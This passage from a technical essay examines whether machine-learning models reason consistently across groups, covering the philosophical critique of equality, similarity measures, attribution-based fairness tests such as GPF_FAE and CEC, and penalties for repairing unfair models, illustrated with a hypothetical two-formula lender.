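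In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen used this gap in a general attack on the principle that likes should be treated alike. He argued that applying the principle requires other values to determine which people and which treatments are alike. Those values already settle how to treat each person, so the principle of equality adds nothing. Westen also thought the principle caused confusion, and he recommended abandoning the language of equality.

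According to the Duke slides, any classifier is fair under some similarity measure. If the distance between two people is defined as the distance between their outcomes, the condition of Dwork and colleagues holds by definition. Likewise, if two applicants count as similar only when the model decides their cases for similar reasons, model C's decision logic is perfectly consistent.

One remedy is to fix the measure without looking at the model's results. Jeremy Waldron's *The Substance of Equality* (1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, explains a related requirement called universalizability. A person who makes a judgement about one case must be willing to make it about every relevantly similar case, and must not choose the standard of similarity to suit the conclusion. In Waldron's example, the only red-haired guest at a party announces that redheads should always get a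 double helping of cake. The rule is general in form, but the guest has evidently picked it for its result. A measure derived from a lender's own decisions has the same fault.

Waldron also shows that how close two things must be to count as equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. Objects of 15.71 and 16.01 ounces differ on a scientific balance, but a grocer's scale shows a pound for both. Someone designing a similarity measure for loans must also decide, for example, whether a $500 difference in income is small enough to ignore.

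The second half of Westen's argument, that equality becomes superfluous, drew more replies. Erwin Chemerinsky and Anthony D'Amato argued that equality has moral content of its own. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that equality is empty because of what the word means.

A police force that requires a minimum height turns away more women than men but applies the same rule to everyone. Westen holds that the real dispute is whether there should be a height rule at all, and Waldron agrees that this puts the issue more clearly. But people then need some way to choose between rules, and Waldron thinks equality helps them do so by requiring equal concern for everyone's interests. For example, a defence of the height rule on the ground that it affirms masculine values fails because it considers only men's interests.

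In Waldron's other example, a government has too few gas masks for everyone it governs. It could give priority to citizens, to rescue workers or to the people most at risk. Equal concern counts against putting citizens first, since that offers non-citizens nothing. It can support putting rescue workers first, because they help everybody, but it can also support putting people without a sealed room first, because their risk of harm in an attack might be 50% rather than 10%. Equal concern does not settle which of these two groups should have priority, so it can guide the choice of a similarity measure but cannot fully determine it.

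Peters accepts that the traditional principle is a tautology, because it says only that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But Peters also identifies a version that is not a tautology, in which the way one person has been treated is itself a reason to treat another the same way. If the lender approves a man by mistake and then correctly refuses a woman with the same file, she has no complaint under the traditional principle, since she got what the rules prescribe. Under the other version, his loan gives her at least some claim to a loan.

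### Justifying what the measure leaves out

Binns applies the emptiness objection to machine learning. Two people from different groups count as similar only if the similarity measure leaves out their protected characteristics, and consistency alone cannot justify leaving them out. The justification has to come from a view about which inequalities are unjust, such as luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control.

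Who counts as similar can depend on how a decision-maker explains a gap between groups. In Binns's example, a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It then treats an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600. A college that attributed the gap to personal choices would not make this adjustment. Dwork and colleagues had already envisaged measures of this kind and mentioned that some admissions offices add points for disadvantaged students.

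Adjusting the measure creates a complication for consistent logic but not for individual fairness. Suppose the college's model uses the SAT result as its score and adds 100 points for group A, so that both applicants score 1600 and individual fairness is satisfied. If the average SAT result is 1400 and the groups are equally large, the attributions for test result and group are (100, 50) for the applicant from group A and (200, −50) for the applicant from group B. These attributions differ by 200 in total, so the model fails the test of consistent logic. If the college instead adds the 100 points before the data reach the model, the model has a single feature, an adjusted result of 1600, and passes because both applicants receive an attribution of 150. The two systems compute the same score for every applicant and differ only in which numbers count as features.

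Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises four objections to the criterion of Dwork and colleagues: similar treatment does not guarantee fair treatment, methods for learning a similarity measure may absorb people's implicit biases, deciding which similarities are relevant depends on prior moral judgements, and some of the values involved may have no common scale. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, agree that defining fairness by similarity is circular and regard individual fairness as a tool for applying a notion of fairness that one already has. Fleisher likewise concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several and not a definition of fairness.

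The first objection also applies to reasons. Waldron quotes an example in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treats everyone equally, and if he has the same reason in every case, his logic is consistent too.

An employer who cannot decide between an inventive candidate and a reliable one illustrates the objection about values without a common scale. If the two were equal in merit, any small advantage, such as one more month of experience, would settle the choice. Often it does not. This pattern, which philosophers call insensitivity to sweetening, suggests that the candidates are neither equal nor ranked. But measuring the distance between them requires an exchange rate that sets how much of a difference in reliability equals a given difference in inventiveness. Fleisher argues that for many tasks no such rate exists.

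This objection has less force if one compares only people who are nearly identical. Two applicants whose incomes are within $500 of each other and whose careers differ by less than three months are close under almost any exchange rate. The definition by Wang and colleagues applies only to such pairs, where the distance is near zero. However, many applicants have no close counterpart in the other group, especially if the lender uses dozens of features, and the criterion does not apply to them.

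### Whether consistent logic is empty too

Comparing reasons still requires a similarity measure, and it also requires choosing how to represent and compare the reasons. In *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, a response to Westen, Burton asks whether rules can be analyzed in the same way as equality. The question also arises for models, since even model C applies one function to everybody.

Yet consistent logic still has some use as a criterion once the relevant features are known. Suppose an auditor believes that income and years in work are relevant to a loan and that sex is not, but has no view on how much each feature should count. The auditor cannot say whether Ana or Ben deserved a loan, but can still object to a lender that gives a thousand dollars of income 2 points for women and 0.2 for men. The lender could defensibly use either formula for all its applicants, so the auditor is objecting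 only to the difference between them.

Westen could reply that this complaint rests on a separate standard, that the weight of income should not depend on sex, and that the word "consistent" adds nothing to it. That seems logically right, but in practice the standard requires much less knowledge than a complete theory of good lending, and anyone who can examine the model can apply it. An auditor and a lender can often agree on which features matter long before they agree on the correct weights.

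However, judging consistency depends mostly on agreement about which features the similarity measure should include. Suppose that model C chooses between the two formulas using a proxy for the applicant's sex, such as visits to a website popular with women. If the similarity measure includes the proxy, a woman who visits the site and an otherwise similar man who does not are far apart, and an auditor has no reason to compare them. If the measure leaves it out, they form a matched pair, and the auditor can see that the model applies different formulas to them. The consistency criterion does not determine which measure is right. That depends on whether browsing habits are a legitimate ground for lending decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed the public on questions of this kind.

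### Learning the measure or asking people

Researchers have tried to obtain similarity measures from existing practice, data and human judgement. Dwork and colleagues note that credit scores and combinations of grades already serve as a kind of similarity measure. They expect machine learning to help measure how similar people in the same group are, but think that comparing people from different groups may require human insight.

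An expert panel would have to judge 319,600 pairs to set every distance among 800 applicants. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask how few questions would be enough to get every distance right to within a fixed factor, such as two. Some distances constrain others, since two applicants who are each within 0.1 of a third should be within 0.2 of each other. But *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reports that no method based on a sample of comparisons can guarantee the condition for every pair, because a violation may always involve two people nobody asked about. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee, which covers average differences within specified sets of comparisons.

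Zemel and colleagues instead learn part of the measure from data. Their method describes each person by their closeness to a small number of invented typical people, or prototypes, using the distance

d(x, v) = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ)²,

where v is a prototype and αᵢ is the importance of feature i. The method adjusts the prototypes and the α's together to achieve three aims: accurate predictions, little loss of information about each person, and equal average closeness of both groups to every prototype. The researchers tested it on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 people in an American income dataset and the records of 147,473 patients. In each case its predictions had a higher consistency score than those of the methods they compared it with.

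None of the three aims refers to anyone's judgement about who is similar. The method also learns separate α's for each group, because different features may be informative in different groups. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where good grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sports does. In the income data, never having married was the feature whose importance differed most between the sexes, and it had more weight for women.

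Such a measure could defeat the purpose of a test for consistent logic. If it is learned from data in which women's loans depended on income and men's on years in work, it may include that difference in its definition of similarity. A model like C would then look consistent. An auditor who uses a learned measure should at least check whether its weights differ between groups and whether anyone can justify the difference.

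Other methods rely on human judgement. Ben-David and colleagues review several:

- Ilvento proposed learning the distance from expert advice. Ben-David and colleagues object that people find similarity hard to quantify and that such methods often need good prior knowledge of which measures are plausible.
- Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) replace distances with a network in which a link joins two people whom a judge considers sufficiently similar.
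- Several papers since 2018 have a judge look at a model's decisions as it makes them and point out unfair ones, so that nobody has to state a measure at all.
- Jung and colleagues (2021) extend this approach to other comparisons between two people, including judgements that one should do at least as well as the other.

Judging which of two people is better qualified may be easier than assigning a distance between them, and it allows for cases in which some people cannot be ranked. It is less useful, though, for comparing the reasons behind their scores. A more qualified applicant should not score lower than a less qualified one, but that does not mean income should count equally for both.

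All these methods reproduce the opinions of the people researchers ask. In the poster *What's fair about individual fairness*, Fleisher points out that biases against marginalised groups are often systematic, so consulting more people does not remove them. Averaging the scores of 100 judges who each make independent errors of about 10 points reduces the error to about 1 point. But if all the judges also underrate one group by 5 points, the average still underrates it by 5.

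According to the Duke slides, a good similarity measure may also be harder to learn than a good classifier. Ben-David and colleagues observe that many practitioners adopt whatever measure is at hand, without arguing that it captures relevant similarity. Some use the last layer of the model, the stage just before the decision. People whom the model places close together there will naturally get similar results, so this approach is largely circular, justifying the model by its own calculations.

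### What makes unfairness individual

Ben-David and colleagues set aside the choice of measure and ask what separates individual fairness from other criteria. They begin with a rejected university applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The applicant's later success suggests that the university made a mistake. The complaint of unfairness is more convincing if the applicant can name a friend from the same school who was admitted with lower grades and test scores.

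They derive three requirements from this. A fairness criterion must rest on comparisons, so a model that is only applied to one kind of person cannot be unfair. For a criterion of individual fairness, any violation must also be provable from a finite group of people, whose treatment shows that the model is unfair however it treats everyone else. The criterion should also identify which people in that group were mistreated.

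The condition of Dwork and colleagues meets the requirement of finite evidence because two people are enough to show a violation. Demographic parity does not meet it, because adding or removing applicants can make the approval rates equal again. But the original condition prohibits a difference between two people without identifying which of them is worse off. Ben-David and colleagues would add a ranking of outcomes, such as a preference for approval over refusal.

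Their approach detects unequal treatment by Ana and Ben's lender that the group criteria missed. For each of the 200 refused applicants in the two middle rows, the lender gave a loan to someone of the other sex with the same figures.

Ana and Ben have no such evidence, since both were approved. Under the definitions of Ben-David and colleagues, a fairness criterion must give the same verdict on any two models that make the same decisions about everyone in the data, so consistent logic does not count as one. Models A and C make the same decisions if each applicant's income figure equals their years figure, but a comparison of attributions would accept only model A.

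Treating the attributions as part of the model's output can repair the mismatch. Two similar people with different attributions are then finite evidence, just as two similar people with different outcomes are. But it is still unclear who was mistreated, because there is no obvious way to rank Ana's list of attributions as better or worse than Ben's. The difference harms the refused applicants in the middle rows, and their evidence is in the decisions.

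Even clear evidence of mistreatment does not determine the remedy. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a group of similar people of whom only one is approved. If the group has 100 people, the 99 who were refused can complain, but the remedy that changes the fewest decisions is to refuse the hundredth as well, which helps nobody. Consistent logic leaves a similar choice open, because Ana and Ben's lender could become consistent by applying either the women's formula or the men's formula to everyone. With the women's formula, 100 men with high salaries and short careers would gain loans and 100 men with low salaries and long careers would lose them. The men's formula would instead change the decisions for women, with 100 gaining loans and 100 losing them.

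## Testing and repairing consistency between two groups

Someone has to notice that a lender uses two formulas before the lender can replace them with one. Anyone can read the formulas of Ana and Ben's lender, but a trained neural network has hundreds or millions of weights, with no labels to show which ones apply only to women. Wang and colleagues therefore test their group definition statistically, by comparing the attributions of similar people from the two groups. They call the test GPF_FAE, for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations.

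### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Draw 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar member of the other group for each of them.
2. Do the same starting from the other group, which brings the total to 100 pairs.
3. Compute SHAP attributions for everyone in the pairs.
4. Measure how far apart the two groups' sets of attributions are, using maximum mean discrepancy.
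5. Shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large. This share is the p-value, and a model with a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

The people tested come from the fifth of the data that Wang and colleagues keep out of training. Drawing from both groups makes the sample represent both. If an auditor drew only women and matched each to the most similar man, men who resemble no woman in the data would rarely enter the test. The search always takes the nearest person, however far away.

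Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that converts the distance between two attribution lists into a similarity. Wang and colleagues use an exponential kernel. In one version, the similarity is exp(−distance/20), so identical lists have a similarity of 1 and lists 20 points apart have about 0.37. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

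If both sets come from the same distribution, a woman's list is about as similar to the men's lists as to other women's lists, and the terms nearly cancel. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) defines the MMD geometrically, as the distance between two points in an abstract space, where the kernel maps each distribution to one of the points.

Ana and Ben's lender can serve as an example. SHAP explains the lender's whole model, with sex as one of the features, so its values differ from those for the two separate formulas. Ana's income adds 20 points if her sex is already known and 11 if it is not, which averages 15.5. The attributions for all four kinds of applicant are:

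| Income ($000), years in work | Women: income, years, sex | Men: income, years, sex |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 14 | +15.5, +6.5, 0 | +6.5, +15.5, 0 |
| 50, 6 | +15.5, −6.5, +9 | +6.5, −15.5, −9 |
| 30, 14 | −15.5, +6.5, −9 | −6.5, +15.5, +9 |
| 30, 6 | −15.5, −6.5, 0 | −6.5, −15.5, 0 |

Suppose the test draws 25 pairs of each kind. With the kernel above, the average similarity is about 0.455 within each group and 0.301 between the groups, so MMD² is about 0.31. It would be zero if the lender applied either formula to everyone. Comparing average attributions would not reveal the difference, because each feature's attributions average zero among both the women and the men.

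Whether 0.31 is large depends on the kernel. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so a larger value can reflect only a change of units. The permutation test provides a standard of comparison. It pools the 200 lists, deals them at random into two sets of 100 and computes the MMD again, usually hundreds or thousands of times. In the example, a typical shuffle gives an MMD² of only about 0.01. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a paper on bacterial genetics that uses the same kind of test, gives the formula for the p-value:

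p = (number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real value, p is 0.001. Wang and colleagues report this p-value as the model's score, so a high score is good. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard instead give the MMD itself as the score, which would make a high score bad.

### Validation on nine datasets

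There is no ground truth for whether a given network reasons fairly, so Wang and colleagues built networks for which they thought they knew the answer. They used one artificial dataset and eight real ones, ranging in size from 1,000 German credit customers to 284,556 people in census data. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

The networks meant to be fair received only features whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10. For two datasets in which the features were more closely related to race, the researchers raised the limit to 0.20. Eight of the nine networks scored between 0.94 and 1.0. The network for German Credit scored 0.525, which was still high enough to pass.

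The networks meant to be unfair received the protected attribute. Wang and colleagues used SHAP to check that it pushed the two groups' scores in opposite directions, for example by raising men's and lowering women's. Ordinary training did not always produce such a network, so on four datasets with similar outcomes for both groups, they first resampled successful cases from the advantaged group until the gap in outcomes exceeded 10 percentage points. On two others, they rewarded the network during training for unequal outcomes. All nine networks scored 0.012 or less.

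The scores separate the two kinds of network cleanly, but the task was easy because the test detects unfairness with SHAP, which Wang and colleagues had already used to confirm that the unfair networks were unfair. The result shows that the matching and the statistics work, but not that SHAP captures how a network decides.

Another difficulty with the fair networks is that Wang and colleagues assume a model trained on fair features is fair. They take this assumption from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose feature-based definition of fairness they reject. Their main objection to that definition, that a list of features does not show how a model uses them, also counts against the assumption. Keeping the assumption while rejecting the definition is not strictly contradictory, since fair features could make a model fair even if an unfair feature did not always make it unfair.

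Low correlation is also a doubtful test of whether a feature is fair. Using medical records might be objectionable even if they have no correlation with sex, and several weakly correlated features can together act as a strong proxy for sex.

A network that doesn't receive the protected attribute passes almost automatically if the matches are close. If a woman and a man have the same value for every feature it receives, it has to give them the same score and the same attributions. The scores near 1.0 therefore partly reflect good matching.

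### A growing weight on the protected attribute

Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether the score also reflects the degree of unfairness. This simpler model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. They trained a regression on the fair features and the protected attribute, then set the protected attribute's weight by hand, trying 50 values on each dataset, starting at zero. The score fell steadily as the weight grew.

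The score can rank versions of one model on one dataset, provided the number of pairs stays the same. Comparing scores across datasets is harder because the largest weight the researchers tried was 0.2 on one dataset and 5 on another. A p-value close to zero also doesn't show whether a difference is large or very large.

Each of these regressions resembles model B, which gives one group a fixed bonus. In the unfair networks, too, the protected attribute helped one group and hurt the other. Wang and colleagues did not deliberately include in their experiments a model like C, where the group determines which other features count. The example of Ana and Ben's lender suggests that the test can detect such a model.

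They repeated the regression experiment with two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's value by its local weight. On every dataset, the scores from the three methods had an average correlation close to 1. The gradient methods took about a quarter of a second per test on average, compared with 85 seconds for SHAP.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the test does not depend on the choice of method, but the methods' agreement on a linear score follows almost directly from their formulas. SHAP and integrated gradients always agree on such a score if the baseline is the average person. Gradient times input gives wⱼxⱼ, which matches them here because the researchers standardised every feature to an average of zero. Explaining the probability instead of the score before the sigmoid would introduce some differences. Even so, logistic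 regression is about the easiest case for agreement, and neural networks would be a harder test.

### Poor matches in German Credit

The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the test draws its 100 pairs from the 200 whom Wang and colleagues kept out of training, so many of the pairs are not very similar. The average distance within a pair was 2.77 standard deviations. Spread evenly over the 15 features, that is a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations on each. A consistent model should give different attributions to people who differ that much.

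When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 people for matches, the average distance fell to 2.33 and the score rose from 0.525 to 0.708. In a Dutch census dataset, where they could vary the number of people searched, the score of a fair network also rose with that number and levelled off at about 1,200. They recommend looking for matches among at least 1,000 people.

For smaller datasets, Wang and colleagues suggest matching each person with an artificial one. Their method estimates how the features are distributed in the other group, generates between 100 and 2,000 artificial people from this estimate, and picks the one closest to the real person. On the German data, this gave more accurate results than matching with real people, and generating more candidates helped only a little. They still prefer real matches where there are enough, because the artificial people may have combinations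 of features that no real applicant has.

Another possibility is to leave out people who have no good match. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* does this by limiting the distance between the two members of a pair. The test would then not measure consistency for the people left out, who may be the most unusual applicants.

A limit on distance could also hide a real problem if the distance includes proxies. In Adult, the American income dataset, one feature records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a husband's nearest match among the women cannot share his value. A strict limit on all features might exclude this pair, even though comparing them can reveal the network's use of the proxy. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* reduces this risk by measuring distance only on financial features that are not strong proxies.

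### What a p-value leaves out

A p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as on the model. With only three pairs, no model could fail the test. Six lists can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two sets leaves the MMD unchanged. At least two of the 20 divisions therefore match the real value, so p cannot be lower than 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs. The fair networks' scores stayed about the same, but the test detected the unfair networks reliably only with more pairs. They chose 100 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. The same network can thus pass with 10 pairs and fail with 100, so a lender who wants to pass has a reason to test few people. With many thousands of pairs, however, the test may detect differences too small to matter to any applicant.

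A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. A bonus of 1 point and a bonus of 10 points could both give a p-value of 0.001. To measure size, an auditor needs a second number, such as the average gap in points between the two attributions of a feature. *Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure, which averages the change in a person's attributions when only the protected attribute changes.

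Matching also changes what the p-value means. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the permutation test relies on exchangeability, which means that if there is no real difference, shuffling the labels must leave the probabilities of the data unchanged. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Matched pairs are not independent, because each person was chosen for resembling someone in the other set, and one person can be the nearest match for several others.

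For independent draws from a single distribution, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5 over many runs. The fair networks scored close to 1 because, with the real labels, each set contains one member of every pair, so the two sets are very similar. A shuffle often puts both members of a pair in the same set, so it tends to produce a larger MMD than the real labels do.

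A difference in logic has to outweigh this advantage before the p-value can fall to 0.05. The test is therefore likely to raise fewer false alarms than the usual 5%, but also to miss some small differences. An auditor could make it more sensitive by shuffling the labels only within each pair. The German Credit figure of 0.525 fits this account, since it is close to the average for unmatched samples.

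### Equal sets, unequal pairs

The group definition concerns pairs of similar people, but the test compares two sets. Once the pairs are in the sets, it ignores who belongs with whom. Suppose that a lender uses Ana's formula for women in cities and men in the countryside, and Ben's formula for men in cities and women in the countryside. City and country applicants are equally common in both groups. For applicants with an income of $50,000 and 14 years in work, SHAP gives these attributions:

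| Where they live | Woman: income, years | Man: income, years |
|---|---|---|
| City | +14, +8 | +8, +14 |
| Countryside | +8, +14 | +14, +8 |

Sex and location get zero for all four. In each row, the woman's and the man's attributions differ by 12 points in total, so the lender violates the group definition in every pair. But the women's column contains the same two lists as the men's, so the MMD is zero, every shuffle gives a value at least as large, and p is 1. The same holds for applicants with other incomes and careers, and drawing more pairs would not help the test detect the violation.

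An exact swap like this is unlikely in practice, but differences could partly cancel in the same way whenever a model favours women in one region or occupation and men in another. If the two members of every pair are equal, the two sets must be equal too, so with good matches a low p-value is evidence against consistency. A high p-value does not show that the model treats each pair alike. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* avoids this problem by comparing the two lists within each pair.

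### Removing or weakening features

When a model fails the test, Wang and colleagues repeat the comparison one feature at a time to look for the cause. They call a feature unfair if its attributions in the two groups differ with a p-value of 0.05 or less. In the artificial dataset, this method identified the protected attribute and its proxy in all ten runs. In the Adult data, it always identified sex and the feature that records husbands and wives, and sometimes race or weekly working hours.

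The average number of unfair features ranged from 1 in a dataset on credit card defaults to 5.5 in the census data, where it varied considerably between runs. Testing many features separately increases the risk of false alarms. If each test had a true error rate of 5%, about two of 36 features would fail by chance, although the matching probably lowers the actual number.

The first repair is to remove the unfair features and train the model again. The scores improved on every dataset and reached or approached 1.0 on six of the nine. Average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5%. The largest loss was 2 percentage points, in the artificial dataset, where the repair removed two of the four features. Most of the gaps in outcomes between the groups narrowed.

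Such a repair works well when the features that fail the test are the protected attribute and its proxies. For Ana and Ben's lender, it would remove the wrong features. Income has attributions of ±15.5 among women and ±6.5 among men, so it counts as unfair, and so does years in work. Sex passes because its attributions are 0, 0, +9 and −9 in both groups. The repair would therefore delete income and years in work and keep only sex, even though deleting sex alone would have forced the lender to use one formula for everybody.

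Testing features separately can also fail to find any cause. Suppose half the women have attributions of (+5, +5) for two features and the other half (−5, −5), while half the men have (+5, −5) and the other half (−5, +5). Each feature's attributions are distributed identically in both groups, but the combinations differ.

A retrained model may decide many cases in a new way, which an organisation might not want. The second repair therefore starts from the existing model and trains it further with a penalty for relying on the unfair features:

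new loss = ordinary loss + α × Σₖ average of |∂L/∂xₖ|,

where L is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the unfair features and the average covers everyone in the training data. Wang and colleagues adapted the penalty from Dimanov and colleagues, who had applied it to the protected attribute alone to show that a model can conceal unfairness from attributions.

The weight α controls the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Wang and colleagues set it to 15. Values below 10 left the features with too much influence, and very large values made the model much less accurate. The scores again improved considerably, but average accuracy fell by 1.8 points, more than twice the loss from retraining. Accuracy on the artificial dataset fell by 5.5 points. A plot of the decisions on the credit card data showed that the modified network stayed closer to the original than the retrained one did.

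The penalty affects some applicants more than others because it uses the slope of the loss. In standard training, this slope equals the feature's local weight in the score before the sigmoid, multiplied by the prediction error. For a borrower who repaid, the error is 0.05 if the model predicted a 95% chance of repayment and 0.5 if it predicted 50%, so an unfair feature counts ten times as much in the second case. The penalty also weakens a feature for everyone, whether or not the model used it differently for the two groups.

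### A penalty during training

Both repairs begin with a model that has already failed the test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead build consistency into training in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. They could not use the test directly, because a p-value from shuffling provides no gradient for a learning algorithm to follow, and computing SHAP values after every training step would take too long.

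They replaced SHAP with local weights, which are quick to compute, and the MMD with a direct comparison inside each pair. Before training begins, the method matches every person in the training data with the most similar member of the other group. The network then minimises

ordinary loss + 0.5 × average over pairs of Σⱼ |gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x′)|,

where gⱼ(x) is the local weight of feature j for person x, and x′ is the person matched with x.

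On six real datasets and one artificial one, the average test score, a p-value, rose from 0.158 with ordinary training to 0.917 with the penalty. Average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%, and training took 8.6 seconds instead of 4.2. An average of p-values is hard to interpret, but five of the seven ordinary networks failed the test at the 0.05 threshold, and all seven networks trained with the penalty passed. The lowest score with the penalty was 0.747, on the Adult data. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.2 points, on data from a bank's marketing campaign.

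These results are stronger evidence because the training did not optimise the test itself. The penalty compares local weights within pairs of training examples, while the test compares SHAP values between sets of people whom the network has not seen. Reducing the penalty still improved the test results. The SHAP values of the protected attribute also fell almost to zero on every dataset. Because the penalty applies to each pair separately, differences cannot cancel across pairs as they do in the example of city and country applicants.

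Comparing local weights, however, can miss a bonus given to one group. Model B gives group 1 a bonus but has the same local weights for everybody, so the penalty is zero, and it would stay zero if the bonus were 100 points. The penalty is also zero for every linear score before the sigmoid, including those of the logistic regressions in the earlier experiment.

Applying the sigmoid first helps with only some pairs of applicants. Suppose model B converts its score into a probability that equals 50% at the threshold of 6.5. The two applicants with 6 for both features score 6 and 7, so their probabilities are 38% and 62%. The curve is equally steep at both points, so their local weights are still the same, although the model refuses one and approves the other. Two applicants with 5.5 for both features would have probabilities of 27% and 50%, where the steepness differs, so the penalty is above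 zero.

A neural network could avoid the penalty in a similar way. The protected attribute is either 0 or 1 for every real person, but the network can also compute a score for values in between. If the score were flat near 0 and near 1 and rose steeply in the middle, the local weight of the attribute would be zero for everyone, despite a large difference in score between the groups. The penalty used to modify an existing model has the same weakness.

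Wang and colleagues' networks evidently did not exploit this. One likely reason is that changing the protected attribute usually alters the local weights of other features too, so the simplest way to reduce the penalty is to stop using the attribute. But their experiments don't guarantee the same result for other kinds of model, and an auditor should still compare attributions and decisions after training.

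The penalty in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* does respond to model B, even though it also uses the score before the sigmoid. According to Popoola and Sheppard, its comparison of each person's attributions under the two groups' baselines amounts, for a linear score, to

Σⱼ (wⱼ × difference between the groups' averages of feature j)²,

counting only people with the same true outcome. For model B, the protected attribute has a weight of 1 and its averages differ by 1, so the bonus adds 1 to the penalty. But because each group has its own baseline, the penalty also falls on model A whenever the groups' average incomes differ.

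## Comparing the model's reasons for matched individuals

A measure that compares the two members of each pair can detect the lender that swaps its formulas between city and countryside. Popoola and Sheppard proposed such a measure, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), in May 2026 in their paper on credit decisions. The score for one person takes four steps:

1. Find the most similar member of the other group who has the same true label. For a borrower who repaid, this must be someone who also repaid. Only a list of approved financial features counts towards similarity.
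2. Compute integrated gradients for both people from one shared baseline, the average of everyone with the first person's group and label.
3. Divide each list of attributions by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squares.
4. Take the straight-line distance between the two scaled lists and halve it.

In symbols, with φ(x) for the attributions of person x and x̃ for the match,

CEC(x, x̃) = ½ ‖ φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − φ(x̃)/‖φ(x̃)‖ ‖.

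After the third step, only the signs of the attributions and the proportions between them matter. The score is 0 if the two lists have the same signs and proportions, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The score equals the sine of half the angle between the lists when they are drawn as arrows. A model's overall score is the average over everyone. The word "counterfactual" refers to the match, a real person who stands in for the applicant as a member of the other group. The method does not use a causal model.

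The two applicants each have 6 for income and 6 for years, and the baseline is 5 for both features. Model C's formulas give attributions of (1, 0) in group 0 and (0, 1) in group 1. These attributions are about 1.41 apart, so the pair scores 0.71. Model A gives both applicants (0.5, 0.5), so the pair scores 0. For the lender with city and country formulas, every pair in the earlier table scores 0.26.

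The score of 0.71 comes from explaining each applicant with the formula for their own group. If group is instead treated as a feature in model C's combined formula, and the baseline has the first applicant's group, the second applicant's list becomes (0.5, 0.5). The line from the baseline to that applicant starts under one formula and ends under the other. The score falls to 0.38, although the model has not changed.

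Matching on the true label can hide discrimination if the label is someone's decision. For example, researchers using American mortgage records often predict whether the lender refused the application, as in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026). If a lender refused a qualified Black applicant because of race, CEC compares that applicant with a white applicant who was also refused. A similar white applicant who got a loan would be the best evidence of discrimination, but CEC excludes that comparison because the two applicants have different labels.

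### Same or different predictions, same or different reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard combine the score with the model's predictions to sort people into four classes, which they call regimes. Models A and C provide an example of each, with applicants written as (income, years) and a baseline of (5, 5):

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | Model A approves both applicants with (6, 6) | Model C approves both applicants with (6, 6) |
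| Different prediction | Model A approves an applicant with (5.6, 5.6) and refuses one with (5.4, 5.4) | Model C approves an applicant with (6, 4) in group 0 and refuses one in group 1 |

The model's treatment of two matched individuals counts as fully fair only if it gives them the same prediction for the same reasons. The researchers concentrate on cases where the predictions match but the reasoning differs, which they call hidden bias.

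Sorting people this way requires a cut-off above which a score counts as different reasoning. The choice matters because a cut-off of 0.2 would put the city and country lender's pairs on the right of the table, and 0.3 would put them on the left. A small change in the scores can also change the class of many people if their scores lie near the cut-off. The share of people in each class is therefore less informative without the average score.

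### Experiments on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard trained neural networks on one synthetic and three real datasets:

- **Synthetic data:** 10,000 invented people with 20 features, of which ten are financial, five are proxies and five are noise. The labels depend only on the financial features (plus random error), and these are independent of the group.
- **German Credit:** 1,000 bank customers, with gender as the protected attribute. The matching uses seven of the 20 features, including the amount and length of the loan and the customer's age.
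- **Adult:** 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, again with gender as the protected attribute. The matching uses capital gains, capital losses, working hours and occupation. It leaves out education and marital status as possible proxies.
- **Mortgages:** American applications from 2024, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The groups are white and non-white applicants, and the matching uses income, loan amount, loan term, property value and two debt ratios.

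One of the six comparison methods is ordinary training without a fairness requirement, and the other five aim at fair outcomes. The disparate impact remover adjusts the features before training so that they reveal less about the group. Hardt's method sets separate thresholds for the two groups after training. Agarwal's method repeatedly changes how much each mistake counts until the groups' error rates are close. A Lagrangian method penalises gaps in error rates and adjusts the penalty during training. Adversarial training adds a second network trained to predict the group from the first network's output.

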